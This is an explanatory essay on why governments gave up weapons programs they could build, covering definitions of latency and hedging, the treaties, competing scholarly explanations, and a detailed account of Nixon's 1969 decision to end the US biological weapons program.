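# Why states have renounced weapons programs they were able to build

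## What does it mean to renounce a weapon a state could build?

Several governments have given up weapons they possessed or were close to building. The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, when it had a working arsenal. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and then took them apart. Sweden worked for more than twenty years on a program that could have led to nuclear weapons, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, agreeing not to build them. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its secret nuclear program. Scholars have studied these decisions mainly to learn how to stop weapons from spreading. The decisions also bear on the newer question of whether a state that leads in AI could choose to forgo superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

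### Renunciation, rollback, latency and hedging

Renunciation is a government's decision to give up a weapon it has, or a program that could produce one. The government may announce the decision at once or later. South Africa's leaders disclosed their bombs only after dismantling them, as Egeland (2021) recounts in *A theory of nuclear disarmament*. Rollback is the physical dismantling of weapons or a weapons program. The two usually go together, but Iraq's nuclear program was rolled back without Iraq freely deciding to give it up. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors destroyed much of the program under the terms of the ceasefire.

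Writers do not all use these terms the same way. Egeland reserves "renunciation" for a state that gives up a complete arsenal, including warheads and dedicated delivery systems, and uses "rollback" for states that changed course before they had a weapon. By his definitions, Sweden and Libya are cases of rollback, not renunciation. Statistical studies tend to use a broader term, "nuclear reversal", for any state that ends or suspends work toward nuclear weapons.

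Latency is the technical ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built it. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan (2010) treats it as the time a government would need to build a bomb if it decided to do so today, starting from its present expertise and equipment. A government hedges when it deliberately keeps its latency so that it can later reverse its decision not to build a weapon. Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, an article that brought the idea of hedging into wide use, places it between the pursuit of a weapon and rollback.

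Outsiders can often see latency but can only infer hedging. Japan has the plants to make bomb material. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, call it arguably the most advanced latent state and regard its aims as purely civilian, while other scholars suspect that Japanese governments have wanted to keep the option open. In 1958, Sweden's parliament funded "protection research", officially the study of how to defend against nuclear attack. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, concludes that this research was in practice a cover for technical preparations that would let Sweden build a weapon quickly. Sweden was hedging at that time, and it renounced the weapon in 1968.

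A state can also lack a weapon because it tried and failed, or because someone stopped it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but we learn little from either loss about why a government would choose restraint. Most states never tried, including some capable ones. Whitlark and Mehta list Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain as countries that could at some point enrich uranium or extract plutonium but never had a weapons program. These countries had nothing to renounce in the sense used here.

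### What a nuclear bomb requires

A nuclear bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split other nuclei. In practice, weapon builders have relied on two materials that sustain the reaction fast enough for an explosion.

Highly enriched uranium is one of the materials that can fuel a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass, today usually by spinning a uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear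 sites, classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent.

The other material is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Operators work by remote control behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), most states that mastered reprocessing did so at first for weapons, and took their plutonium mainly from military production reactors rather than commercial power plants.

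The remaining work, on explosives, electronics and the design of the device, is difficult, but many industrial countries could do it. Sweden's defence research agency concluded as early as 1955 that the country could build a bomb if it had plutonium. Sagan notes that no state can make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Scholars who neglected this condition produced some odd results. Sagan reviews studies that measured "nuclear capability" by general industrial signs, such as steel output, nitric acid production and the manufacture of cars and radios. One found 34 capable states in 1982, and an update that assumed any country could buy uranium found 48 in 1992. A later index by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei,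 then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, "if they have the required fissile material". Greenpeace dropped that condition and claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months.

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) examined the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and found that 31 of them had built at least one enrichment or reprocessing facility between 1939 and 2012. They required at least two independent sources for each facility. Even this is a generous measure of latency, since it includes laboratory installations that could yield only small amounts of material. Still, it bases capability on producing fissile material, the step that holds states back.

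### Biological weapons, toxins and chemical weapons

Biological weapons spread living agents or viruses that infect people, animals or crops and multiply inside them. A tiny dose can be enough to cause illness, which usually begins days later, and some agents, such as smallpox, spread from person to person. Chemical weapons such as mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin are synthetic poisons. They act within minutes or hours and do not multiply, so an army needs large quantities to cover a battlefield.

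Toxins fall between biological and chemical weapons. Living organisms produce them, as a bacterium produces botulinum toxin, but toxins are not alive and cannot spread from person to person. Chemists can also synthesize some of them. A government that renounces biological weapons therefore has to decide whether to include toxins. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and took several more months to decide about toxins.

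Biological weapons programs have no step equivalent to uranium enrichment. Many dangerous agents occur in nature, and the fermenters that grow them resemble those that vaccine makers use. A state that destroys its biological arsenal therefore keeps much of its ability to rebuild it. The similarity in equipment also makes it harder for others to verify that a government is keeping its renunciation, because an inspector who finds a fermenter learns very little about its purpose.

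### What the treaties prohibit

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but it does not prohibit states from developing, making or storing them. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so for them the Protocol banned only first use. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975, so no treaty required the United States to give up its biological arsenal in 1969.

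The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention goes much further. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. This carve-out allows vaccine research and defensive work to continue. The Convention set up no inspectorate. A separate 1993 convention covers chemical weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes both agreements as bans on the weapons themselves.

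The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, bars non-nuclear members from developing nuclear weapons but exempts five states that had already tested them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* contrasts this exemption with the five states' duty under Article VI to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

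The NPT also has a large exception, because non-nuclear members keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Whitlark and Mehta stress that acquiring latency does not break the treaty. A member may lawfully build an enrichment plant under inspection, and Article X lets it leave the treaty with ninety days' notice. Sweden gave up its weapons option by signing the treaty, while South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs. Libya had been a member since 1975, so it had already promised not to have the program it surrendered in 2003.

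### How many states tried, and how many stopped

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, traced the start and end of every known nuclear weapons effort. By his count, some 31 countries at least explored a program, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 countries explored a program without launching one, and 7 launched one without acquiring deliverable weapons. South Africa is the only one of the ten that no longer has them, which leaves the nine nuclear-armed states that Knox and Squassoni (2021) count today.

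These figures are less certain than they look. A second announcement of Bleek's paper, from one of the two research centres that published it, puts the number of launched programs at 16. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states that have been able to make bomb material, of which 10 acquired weapons, 5 never had a weapons program and 17 had a program but did not end up with a bomb. Bleek's 17 is a different count, because it includes the ten states that succeeded. The number of countries that stopped short after starting a program is therefore 7 or 17, depending on where one draws the line, and 21 if mere exploration counts. Surveys that count every program a government undertook or considered give totals between about 31 and 38.

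Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "program". Committee studies, a research reactor with a design suited to weapons work and a funded effort to build a warhead are all evidence of interest, but scholars set the threshold at different places. Datasets also miss programs that nobody has discovered. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) argues that the intelligence estimates behind many classifications were alarmist and attributed an intention to build weapons to states that had little or none. If he is right, the record also overstates restraint, because it counts some governments that never wanted the bomb as having sought it and then changed their minds.

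Sources also differ on how many states have had nuclear weapons. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, counts thirteen rather than ten. The extra three are presumably Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them up within a few years. Some writers deny that the three ever possessed these weapons, because Moscow held the launch codes for the long-range missiles. Egeland answers that they could in time have broken the codes, and that Belarus and Ukraine controlled short-range weapons that needed none. He also points out that none of the three had a complete industry for making and maintaining warheads. Because they inherited their weapons, they are a poor guide to what a state does with weapons it has built itself.

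### The four cases by capability

The United States stood at the top of the scale. In 1969 its army had selected and tested several biological agents, ran a production plant for them at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and held stocks of agent and filled munitions. South Africa came next, with six complete nuclear weapons and the plants that had made their uranium. It kept much of its latency after the rollback. Sagan notes that in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, under IAEA inspection.

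Sweden's position is harder to describe fairly. Its planners had aimed at 100 tactical weapons for use against an invading army. Jonter writes that by 1968 the two organisations in charge had, in principle, assembled all the resources they needed, but he also lists three things still missing: a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, a secure supply of the heavy water that the Swedish reactor design required, and further work on the aircraft that would carry the bombs. Sweden was a capable industrial state, but it had not taken the hardest step, separating plutonium, and would still have needed years and a good deal of money to finish.

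Libya only partly fits the phrase "able to build". It had bought centrifuge equipment through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had no working enrichment plant and had made no bomb material. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, lists it with Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran among the states that tried to get a bomb in secret and "were caught before succeeding". Libya's decision to give up its program is good evidence about how a government can be brought to abandon a slow program that has been discovered, but much weaker evidence about a government that knows it can finish.

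A state that renounces a weapon gives up more than a technical capability. Egeland proposes three conditions for what he calls a hard case of nuclear disarmament: the state must dismantle its whole arsenal, it must do so despite an active weapons industry, with officials, officers and firms that have a stake in keeping the arsenal, and it must have a public culture that treats the weapons as essential to the nation's safety. South Africa meets the first condition and largely meets the second, since its weapons establishment resisted behind closed doors. It hardly meets the third, because the government had never admitted to having the bombs and so had never taught the public to rely on them. Renunciations of biological and other non-nuclear weapons meet each condition only in part, and programs that ended before a bomb existed fail all three on a strict reading. Egeland finds no historical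 case of nuclear disarmament that meets all three conditions.

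## Which explanations compete, and how can they be told apart?

Scholars disagree about why governments gave up their weapons. Some think the weapon had little military use, or that the threat behind it had faded. Others credit a powerful ally, a change in who held power at home, or a new idea of what a respectable state does. Still others point to one leader's beliefs, or to cost. Several of these can be true of the same decision, so a historian has to ask what evidence each would have left in the record.

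In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) set out three of the explanations as rival "models", and used each to explain both why states build nuclear weapons and why they refrain. He was arguing against what he saw as a near-consensus among American policymakers and scholars that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way, and otherwise willingly go without.

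### Threat and military utility

Sagan's security model comes from neorealism, which holds that states have no higher authority to protect them and must look after themselves. When a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds its own and a weak one looks for a nuclear-armed ally. Each new arsenal then threatens other states. Neorealist writers trace a chain from the American bomb to the Soviet one, and from China's test in 1964 to India's in 1974 and then to Pakistan's program.

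One explanation is that states renounce weapons programs when they face no threat or when the threat goes away. On this account, Argentina and Brazil could abandon their programs in 1990 because they had not fought each other since 1828. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

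States can also give up a weapon because it is of little use, even while the threat remains. Sagan notes that states held back from chemical weapons partly because commanders had other weapons they thought more effective, and partly because they feared retaliation in kind. If a reduced threat explains the decision, the decision should follow that change, and the government should want to keep the ability to restart the program. If low utility explains it, officers should have rated the weapon poorly before the decision, with the threat still in place, and should have put up little resistance to losing it.

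The strongest evidence against the security model comes from comparing states that faced the same threat. France built the bomb, while West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden did not, although the Soviet Union threatened most of them at least as much. The French government also started secret weapons research in December 1954 and authorized money for a prototype in May 1955, before the event that many writers say prompted its decision. That event was the Suez crisis of 1956, when Soviet threats and American economic pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. Sweden weakens the comparison, however, because it also pursued a weapon for many years before giving it up.

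Sagan accepts that the security model best explains the largest number of decisions to build, but he argues that it explains other cases badly, including several cases of restraint.

### Pressure and protection from a powerful ally

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, explains the smaller number mainly by the political climate the United States created, which encouraged governments to forgo the weapon or restrain their programs. According to Bell et al. (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, Washington did this by persuading and coercing both allies and adversaries, building international institutions, and promoting norms of restraint. They think this policy is losing its force as the balance of power shifts and American politics polarizes. That matters because, under Levite's idea of hedging, a state that has only paused its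 program may resume it. Levite therefore treats buying time as the central aim of policy.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that protecting an ally may not be enough to keep it from building nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it.

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, doubts that protection is either necessary or sufficient for a state to renounce nuclear weapons. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course without a guarantee of protection, while superpower commitments did not persuade North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan or Israel to stop. She adds that both superpowers pressed steadily against the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, while the policies of individual states kept shifting. Steady pressure cannot explain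 why one state stopped and another did not. But it can help to explain why so few states acquired nuclear weapons, which is Levite's question, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to.

If pressure from an ally decided a case, both governments' archives should show a demand or an offer shortly before the decision. Diplomats should have led the argument for stopping, and the government should have kept whatever parts of the program its ally would tolerate. It should also have reconsidered the decision when the ally's protection looked weaker. This explains little about the United States' decision in 1969, because the United States had no protector.

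### Domestic politics and the world economy

In Sagan's domestic politics model, a weapons program benefits groups within a state, whether or not the state as a whole gains. Laboratory scientists gain money and prestige, a branch of the armed forces gains a mission, and politicians gain votes. A foreign threat lets them press for a program they already wanted.

His main example is India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after it fought a war with India. Under the security model, India should have rushed to build its own bomb or looked hard for a protector, but it did neither. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a weapon, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one. They compromised on preparations for a "peaceful" explosion, which Bhabha's successor halted.

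Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974 on the advice of a small circle of aides and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government was struggling with recession, riots and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third within a month of the test. Sagan concedes that none of this proves a domestic motive, but it does show that nobody in the government had seriously examined the military case.

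Domestic change can also end a program without any change in the threat. A new government can blame its predecessor for the policy, the program's supporters can lose an internal struggle, or an outgoing government may not trust its successors with the weapon. Argentina's defeat by Britain, a nuclear power, in the 1982 Falklands War should have made a bomb more attractive, but new civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil abandoned programs that the military and the atomic agencies had run as their own.

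Sagan takes his account of Argentina and Brazil from Solingen, who offers a more precise domestic theory. She divides ruling coalitions by what they want from the world economy. Liberalizing coalitions draw support from banks, exporters, central banks and finance ministries, and skilled professionals, who want foreign markets, loans and technology. Their opponents include firms that compete with imports, state employees, and nationalist or radical religious movements. Since the 1970s, refusing full inspection has reduced states' access to markets, capital and technology, and that loss matters more to liberalizing coalitions.

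Leaders who are trying to cut state enterprises and deficits have domestic reasons to dislike a large, secretive nuclear program, because it adds to both. They therefore lose little by giving it up. In *Author's Response*, a later defence of her book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen includes damage to reputation among the harms that such leaders want to avoid.

Solingen's theory does not attribute renunciation to democracy. Military dictatorships in Brazil and Argentina began cooperating on nuclear matters in 1980, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up the weapon. She limits her argument to second-tier states, which she calls "fence-sitters", and thinks security competition explains the first five nuclear powers almost by itself, so the theory was never meant for a country like the United States. It should also explain Sweden less well, because Sweden decided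 in the 1960s, before most of the economic penalties existed.

If domestic political and economic interests explain why a state gave up its weapons program, we would expect the decision to coincide with a change of ruling coalition or an opening of the economy, even if the threat stayed the same. We would also expect finance officials and exporters to favour the decision and the nuclear agency to resist it.

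### Norms and status

In Sagan's third model, weapons are symbols. Some very poor countries have national airlines because their leaders believe a modern state must have one, and Sagan argues that governments have wanted the bomb for similar reasons. When a strategist sent Charles de Gaulle a book on French nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important issue was whether France would remain France.

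The Non-Proliferation Treaty later changed what nuclear weapons symbolized. In the 1960s a new nuclear power was grouped with France and China, but by the 1990s it would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. Several prominent scholars urged Ukraine to keep the more than 4,000 Soviet weapons it had inherited, as protection against Russia. Support for an independent arsenal rose in polls from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Parliament nevertheless voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

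Sagan also calls economic pressure clearly critical to Ukraine's decision. He argues that the nonproliferation norm made this pressure more effective, because governments could more credibly threaten joint sanctions against a state that broke a shared rule. He makes the same point about the slave trade, where Britain used its warships to turn a moral conviction into an international rule. Maria Rost Rublee, Nina Tannenwald and other scholars have since studied nuclear norms much more closely.

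If norms led a government to renounce a weapons program, arguments about what is proper, or about the country's reputation, should appear in its private papers as well as its speeches. The decision should follow a change in the standard, such as a new treaty. We would also expect a government concerned with its reputation to renounce the program publicly and invite inspection, since a secret renunciation would not improve its reputation abroad.

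### Leaders' beliefs and cost

Some scholars, notably Jacques Hymans, explain renunciation by the convictions of individual leaders. If they are right, policy should change with the leader even when threats, allies and the ruling coalition stay the same, and the leader should have held those views before taking office. But private beliefs are hard to establish. Indira Gandhi asked no questions at the secret meetings that led to India's 1974 nuclear test, and even scientists who had pushed for it say nobody can know her reasons.

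If cost was decisive, finance ministries should have pressed for cancellation, and the program should have stopped just before an expensive stage while cheap research continued. But supporters and opponents of a program both use cost estimates to win arguments. In India, Shastri cited estimates of $42 million to $84 million for an atomic arsenal. Bhabha claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, which left out the reactors, the plants to separate plutonium and the loss of scientists from development work. Solingen cites an estimate that a weapons program would cost three-quarters as much as India's proposed five-year plan.

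Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear program if it was satisfied with its conventional arms. Pakistan later built the bomb. His remark reads more like a request for conventional weapons than a judgement about the budget. The price of a program is also distinct from the income a state forgoes by not developing a technology.

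### Why the evidence misleads

Competing causes often occur together, and in South Africa timing alone cannot show whether a reduced threat or a new president led the country to give up its bombs. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and immediately asked for a report on dismantling them. He later told parliament that the threat had receded, citing a ceasefire in Angola, independence for Namibia and the end of the Cold War. Sagan objects that the Berlin Wall fell only in November 1989, after de Klerk had asked for the report. But the Namibia agreement dates from 1988, so the threat was already shrinking when de Klerk took office.

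Nearly all leaders later justify their decisions as serving the national interest. Gandhi denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she admitted that the test "would have been useful for elections". Documents written before a decision deserve more weight than speeches and memoirs, but officials also write memos to persuade, as Bhabha's figures show.

Sometimes the records that might show a government's motives no longer exist. South Africa burned its design documents and the records of its decisions before it announced that the program had existed. Sagan takes the burning as evidence that the government feared what its successors might do. A wish to stop the designs from spreading could explain burning them, but it would not explain burning the records of who decided what.

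Hindsight can also distort explanations. Once a government has given up a weapon, its officials have strong reason to call it useless, and historians are tempted to agree. Sagan describes scholars who start from a decision and work backwards to the change in threat that "must" have caused it. Researchers can guard against this by checking what officers wrote while they still expected to keep the weapon, and whether other states with similar knowledge still wanted it.

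Solingen objects that fear for survival is compatible with almost any policy, from an open arsenal to total renunciation. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, defends the security model by arguing that security concerns also underlie domestic politics and norms. That may be right, but it makes the model harder to test, because a decision that followed an election or a treaty can also count as a response to threat.

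All these explanations fail if the government never wanted the weapon, which Levite suspects was true in some cases. He therefore insists that any study of reversal use good primary records.

### What each explanation predicts

Sagan and Solingen spell out some of the traces below, mainly those about timing and who took part. The rest, including what a state keeps, are inferred from their reasoning. A trace is the strongest evidence when only one explanation predicts it.

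| Explanation | When the decision comes | Who argues for stopping | Private papers and public speeches | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military utility | After poor tests or reviews, with the threat unchanged | Officers and defence planners | Doubts appear in private well before the decision | Weapons it thinks better, and defensive research |
| Reduced threat | Soon after a rival weakens or a war ends | Defence and foreign ministries | Secret threat assessments fall first | Latency, in case the threat returns |
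| Ally's pressure or protection | After a demand, an offer or a threat to leave | Diplomats | Papers dwell on the ally, speeches on principle | Whatever the ally tolerates |
| Domestic politics | After a change of government or an economic opening | Finance officials, exporters, rivals of the program | Papers weigh loans, budgets or successors, speeches the national interest | Inspected civilian industry, or nothing if successors are the worry |
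| Norms and status | After a treaty or campaign changes the standard | Diplomats, scientists, campaigners | Arguments about propriety or reputation appear in both | Little, and open to inspection |
| Leader's beliefs | Soon after the leader takes office | The leader, often against advisers | The leader held the same view before taking office | Varies, and a successor may reverse it |
| Cost | In a budget crisis or before an expensive stage | Finance ministry | Papers contain detailed estimates | Cheap research without the costly plants |

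## Why did Nixon give up biological weapons in 1969?

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, ten months after he took office. The United States was fighting in Vietnam, the Soviet Union was still its main enemy, and the program had only recently produced usable weapons. The government has since released most of the working papers and the minutes of the main meetings, so historians can follow the decision almost week by week.

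### The arsenal and the doctrine

The United States started its germ weapons program in 1942 and soon based it at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. In 1944 Winston Churchill ordered 500,000 anthrax bombs from the United States so that Britain could retaliate if Germany attacked it with disease. The United States built a large plant in Indiana to fill the order, but the war ended before it was running properly. In 1953 the United States built another plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, to grow the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a long feverish illness that seldom kills.

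By the late 1960s the Army stocked seven biological agents, which the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker lists in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a popular history of the program. Anthrax and tularemia bacteria were lethal. The microbes that cause brucellosis and Q fever and the Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus were meant to make people too ill to fight. The other two agents were toxins, the lethal botulinum and the incapacitating staphylococcal enterotoxin B. The Army had tested such weapons on a large scale. In one series of trials in the mid-1960s, a jet sprayed bacteria over the Pacific at night, upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

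The lethal part of the stock was small. In November 1969, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stockpiles came to pounds, not tons, according to meeting minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014). A 1970 inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The plant at Pine Bluff mattered more. Wheeler said it could start production in 30 days, but would take two to three years to reactivate if it closed.

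Successive governments had never settled what the weapons were for. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, from 1960, records that under a 1950 policy the United States would use gas only in retaliation. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration adopted a looser rule, under which the armed forces would be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever these made them more effective, provided the president approved. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) concluded that the country had no fully developed national policy on either kind of weapon.

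### Laird asks for a review

The public controversy that led to the review was almost entirely about chemicals. In 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah accidentally killed some 3,000 sheep nearby. The next year a nerve agent leak exposed American soldiers on Okinawa. Critics at home and abroad attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, while diplomats at the United Nations worked to outlaw chemical and biological warfare. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who is sympathetic to the weapons programs, traces the review to these pressures and calls the reason "largely political, not pragmatic".

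Germ weapons became part of the controversy mostly because officials and critics alike spoke of chemical and biological warfare, or "CBW", as a single subject. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, thought this endangered the chemical weapons he wanted to keep. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review and warned that criticism would grow. Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), directing the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the science adviser and the arms control agency to examine the foreign threat, the possible uses of the weapons, the costs, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

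That summer Laird told his staff to stop using the term CBW, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 9 August, three months before Nixon's decision, he publicly distinguished chemical weapons from biological ones. He said the United States needed a chemical deterrent because armies in the twentieth century had used gas only against opponents who could not answer in kind, and he cited the First World War, Ethiopia and Yemen. He doubted that biological weapons deterred anyone, since the victim of an attack might not know who had launched it, which weakened any threat to retaliate. He defended only continued biological research, to improve vaccines and avoid technological surprise.

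Congress was also restricting chemical and biological weapons. Senator Thomas McIntyre had proposed an amendment to the defence budget, which Laird's staff helped him revise, and it became law in November 1969. It cut off funding for open-air tests and transport of lethal agents inside the United States unless the government certified that they were vital to national security, and it barred the purchase of new munitions designed for chemical or biological agents.

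### The study divides the Pentagon

The Defense Department was late with its contribution, so Kissinger extended the deadline from 5 September to 5 October. The department was divided. Laird's civilian staff recommended keeping only a defensive biological research program. They also wanted to destroy old stocks of mustard and phosgene gas and develop "binary" chemical weapons, which keep two safer ingredients separate until use. The Joint Chiefs opposed any declaration against first use, and on 17 October Wheeler sent Laird their case for keeping both offensive and defensive capabilities.

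The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, had studied the question over the summer. Its panel on these weapons, chaired by the physician Ivan Bennett, went further than Laird's staff. It recommended that the government renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, and destroy the stockpile without replacing it. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent the panel's findings to Kissinger on 22 October and endorsed them. He also urged wide publicity for such a decision, to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

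Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger, was making a similar case from outside the government. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) credits him with a petition of more than 5,000 scientists against biological weapons, and says Kissinger took up the question with him after a chance meeting at an airport. This account is partisan and wrongly claims that Nixon stopped all research, so the airport story deserves some caution. The contact itself is well documented. Correspondence in the Meselson CBW Archive shows that in June 1969 Kissinger thanked Meselson for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a lethal microbe. The archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper on the Geneva Protocol that Meselson circulated in September. Wampler writes that Meselson also gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk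 and limited usefulness. It is hard to tell how much Meselson influenced the decision, because the science panel and Laird's staff reached much the same conclusion.

On 30 October, Kissinger took the matter to the Review Group, a committee of officials below cabinet rank. His staff had narrowed the choices on germ weapons to three, which are listed in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The United States could keep a full capability, keep only agents that incapacitate, or keep only research, either for both offence and defence or for defence alone.

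Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, made three arguments for keeping the weapons. He thought that the armed forces could not test their defences without offensive weapons. He also warned that after a strict nuclear arms control agreement, the Soviet Union might have a strong biological force and the United States nothing to match it. Finally, he argued that biological weapons could help American troops capture an island without destroying it. He said an agent could give everyone there a high fever that began within two to four days and lasted a week to ten days. Asked whether this would kill people who were already weak, he conceded that some would die, possibly children, the elderly and the sick.

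Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, doubted that officers would choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response, and said there was little data even for the island case. Kissinger asked why the United States would need them if it was going to use nuclear weapons. Vannoy answered that it depended on how much destruction one wanted. Ronald Spiers of the State Department, who had chaired the study, saw a consensus for keeping only research, including enough offensive work to guide the defence.

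The CIA's representative at the meeting had no information on Soviet plans for biological weapons, and Richard Helms, the agency's director, prepared to tell Nixon in November that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". American officials did not know how large the Soviet threat was, so Nixon's decision cannot have been a response to a falling threat.

### Wheeler's case, and how he came to yield

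Nixon met the National Security Council, his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, on 18 November. Wheeler spoke first, mostly about chemical weapons. He argued that biological weapons were mainly useful as a deterrent, and that without them the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, risking nuclear war. No allied country had a program the United States could rely on instead. The American program cost about $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and most of its work was research and testing. Because it was hard to verify what an enemy had, the Chiefs thought it wise to keep the stockpile and the option to produce more.

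DuBridge replied that a biological counterattack would come too late. The first victims might take two weeks to fall ill, and retaliation might take two more weeks. He added that scientists did not know how the agents would spread or whether they would cause epidemics. He thought chemical weapons were the better choice if the United States needed something short of nuclear weapons.

Nixon then asked whether a treaty Britain had proposed that summer, which would ban biological weapons outright, would still allow defensive research. Philip Farley of the arms control agency was unsure, but William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought the language was flexible enough. Wheeler then gave way, saying that the Chiefs "don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW" and would be content with a minimal defensive research program.

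Nobody is recorded as offering Wheeler anything in return for his concession. But he had just heard that defensive research could continue, and the Chiefs cared far more about the chemical stocks, which Vannoy had said in October they would fight to keep. Laird then argued that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that opposition to germ warfare was also weakening support for chemical weapons. He wanted to renounce biological weapons, continue research on immunization, and defend chemical weapons. Rogers remarked that there was not really much disagreement. Kissinger suggested that Nixon reflect for a day before issuing an order.

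### The announcement and the secret order

On 25 November Nixon declared that the United States would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons", including those that only incapacitate. He ordered plans for disposing of the stockpile and confined biological research to defensive measures such as immunization. He also backed the aims of the British draft treaty and said he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The United States had already promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, and he extended that promise to incapacitating ones.

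The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, the classified order of the same day, contains two qualifications. It allowed defensive research to include work on "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists needed to understand to plan defences, a narrower version of what Vannoy had asked for. And the promises about chemical weapons did not cover riot control agents or herbicides. Nixon had told the council a week earlier, "We need tear gas and will use it," and he was willing to ratify the Geneva Protocol only while stating that it did not forbid the use of these agents in war.

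Nixon's order let the Army keep chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, but no biological weapons, even for retaliation. He also ended official use of the term CBW, as Laird had wanted.

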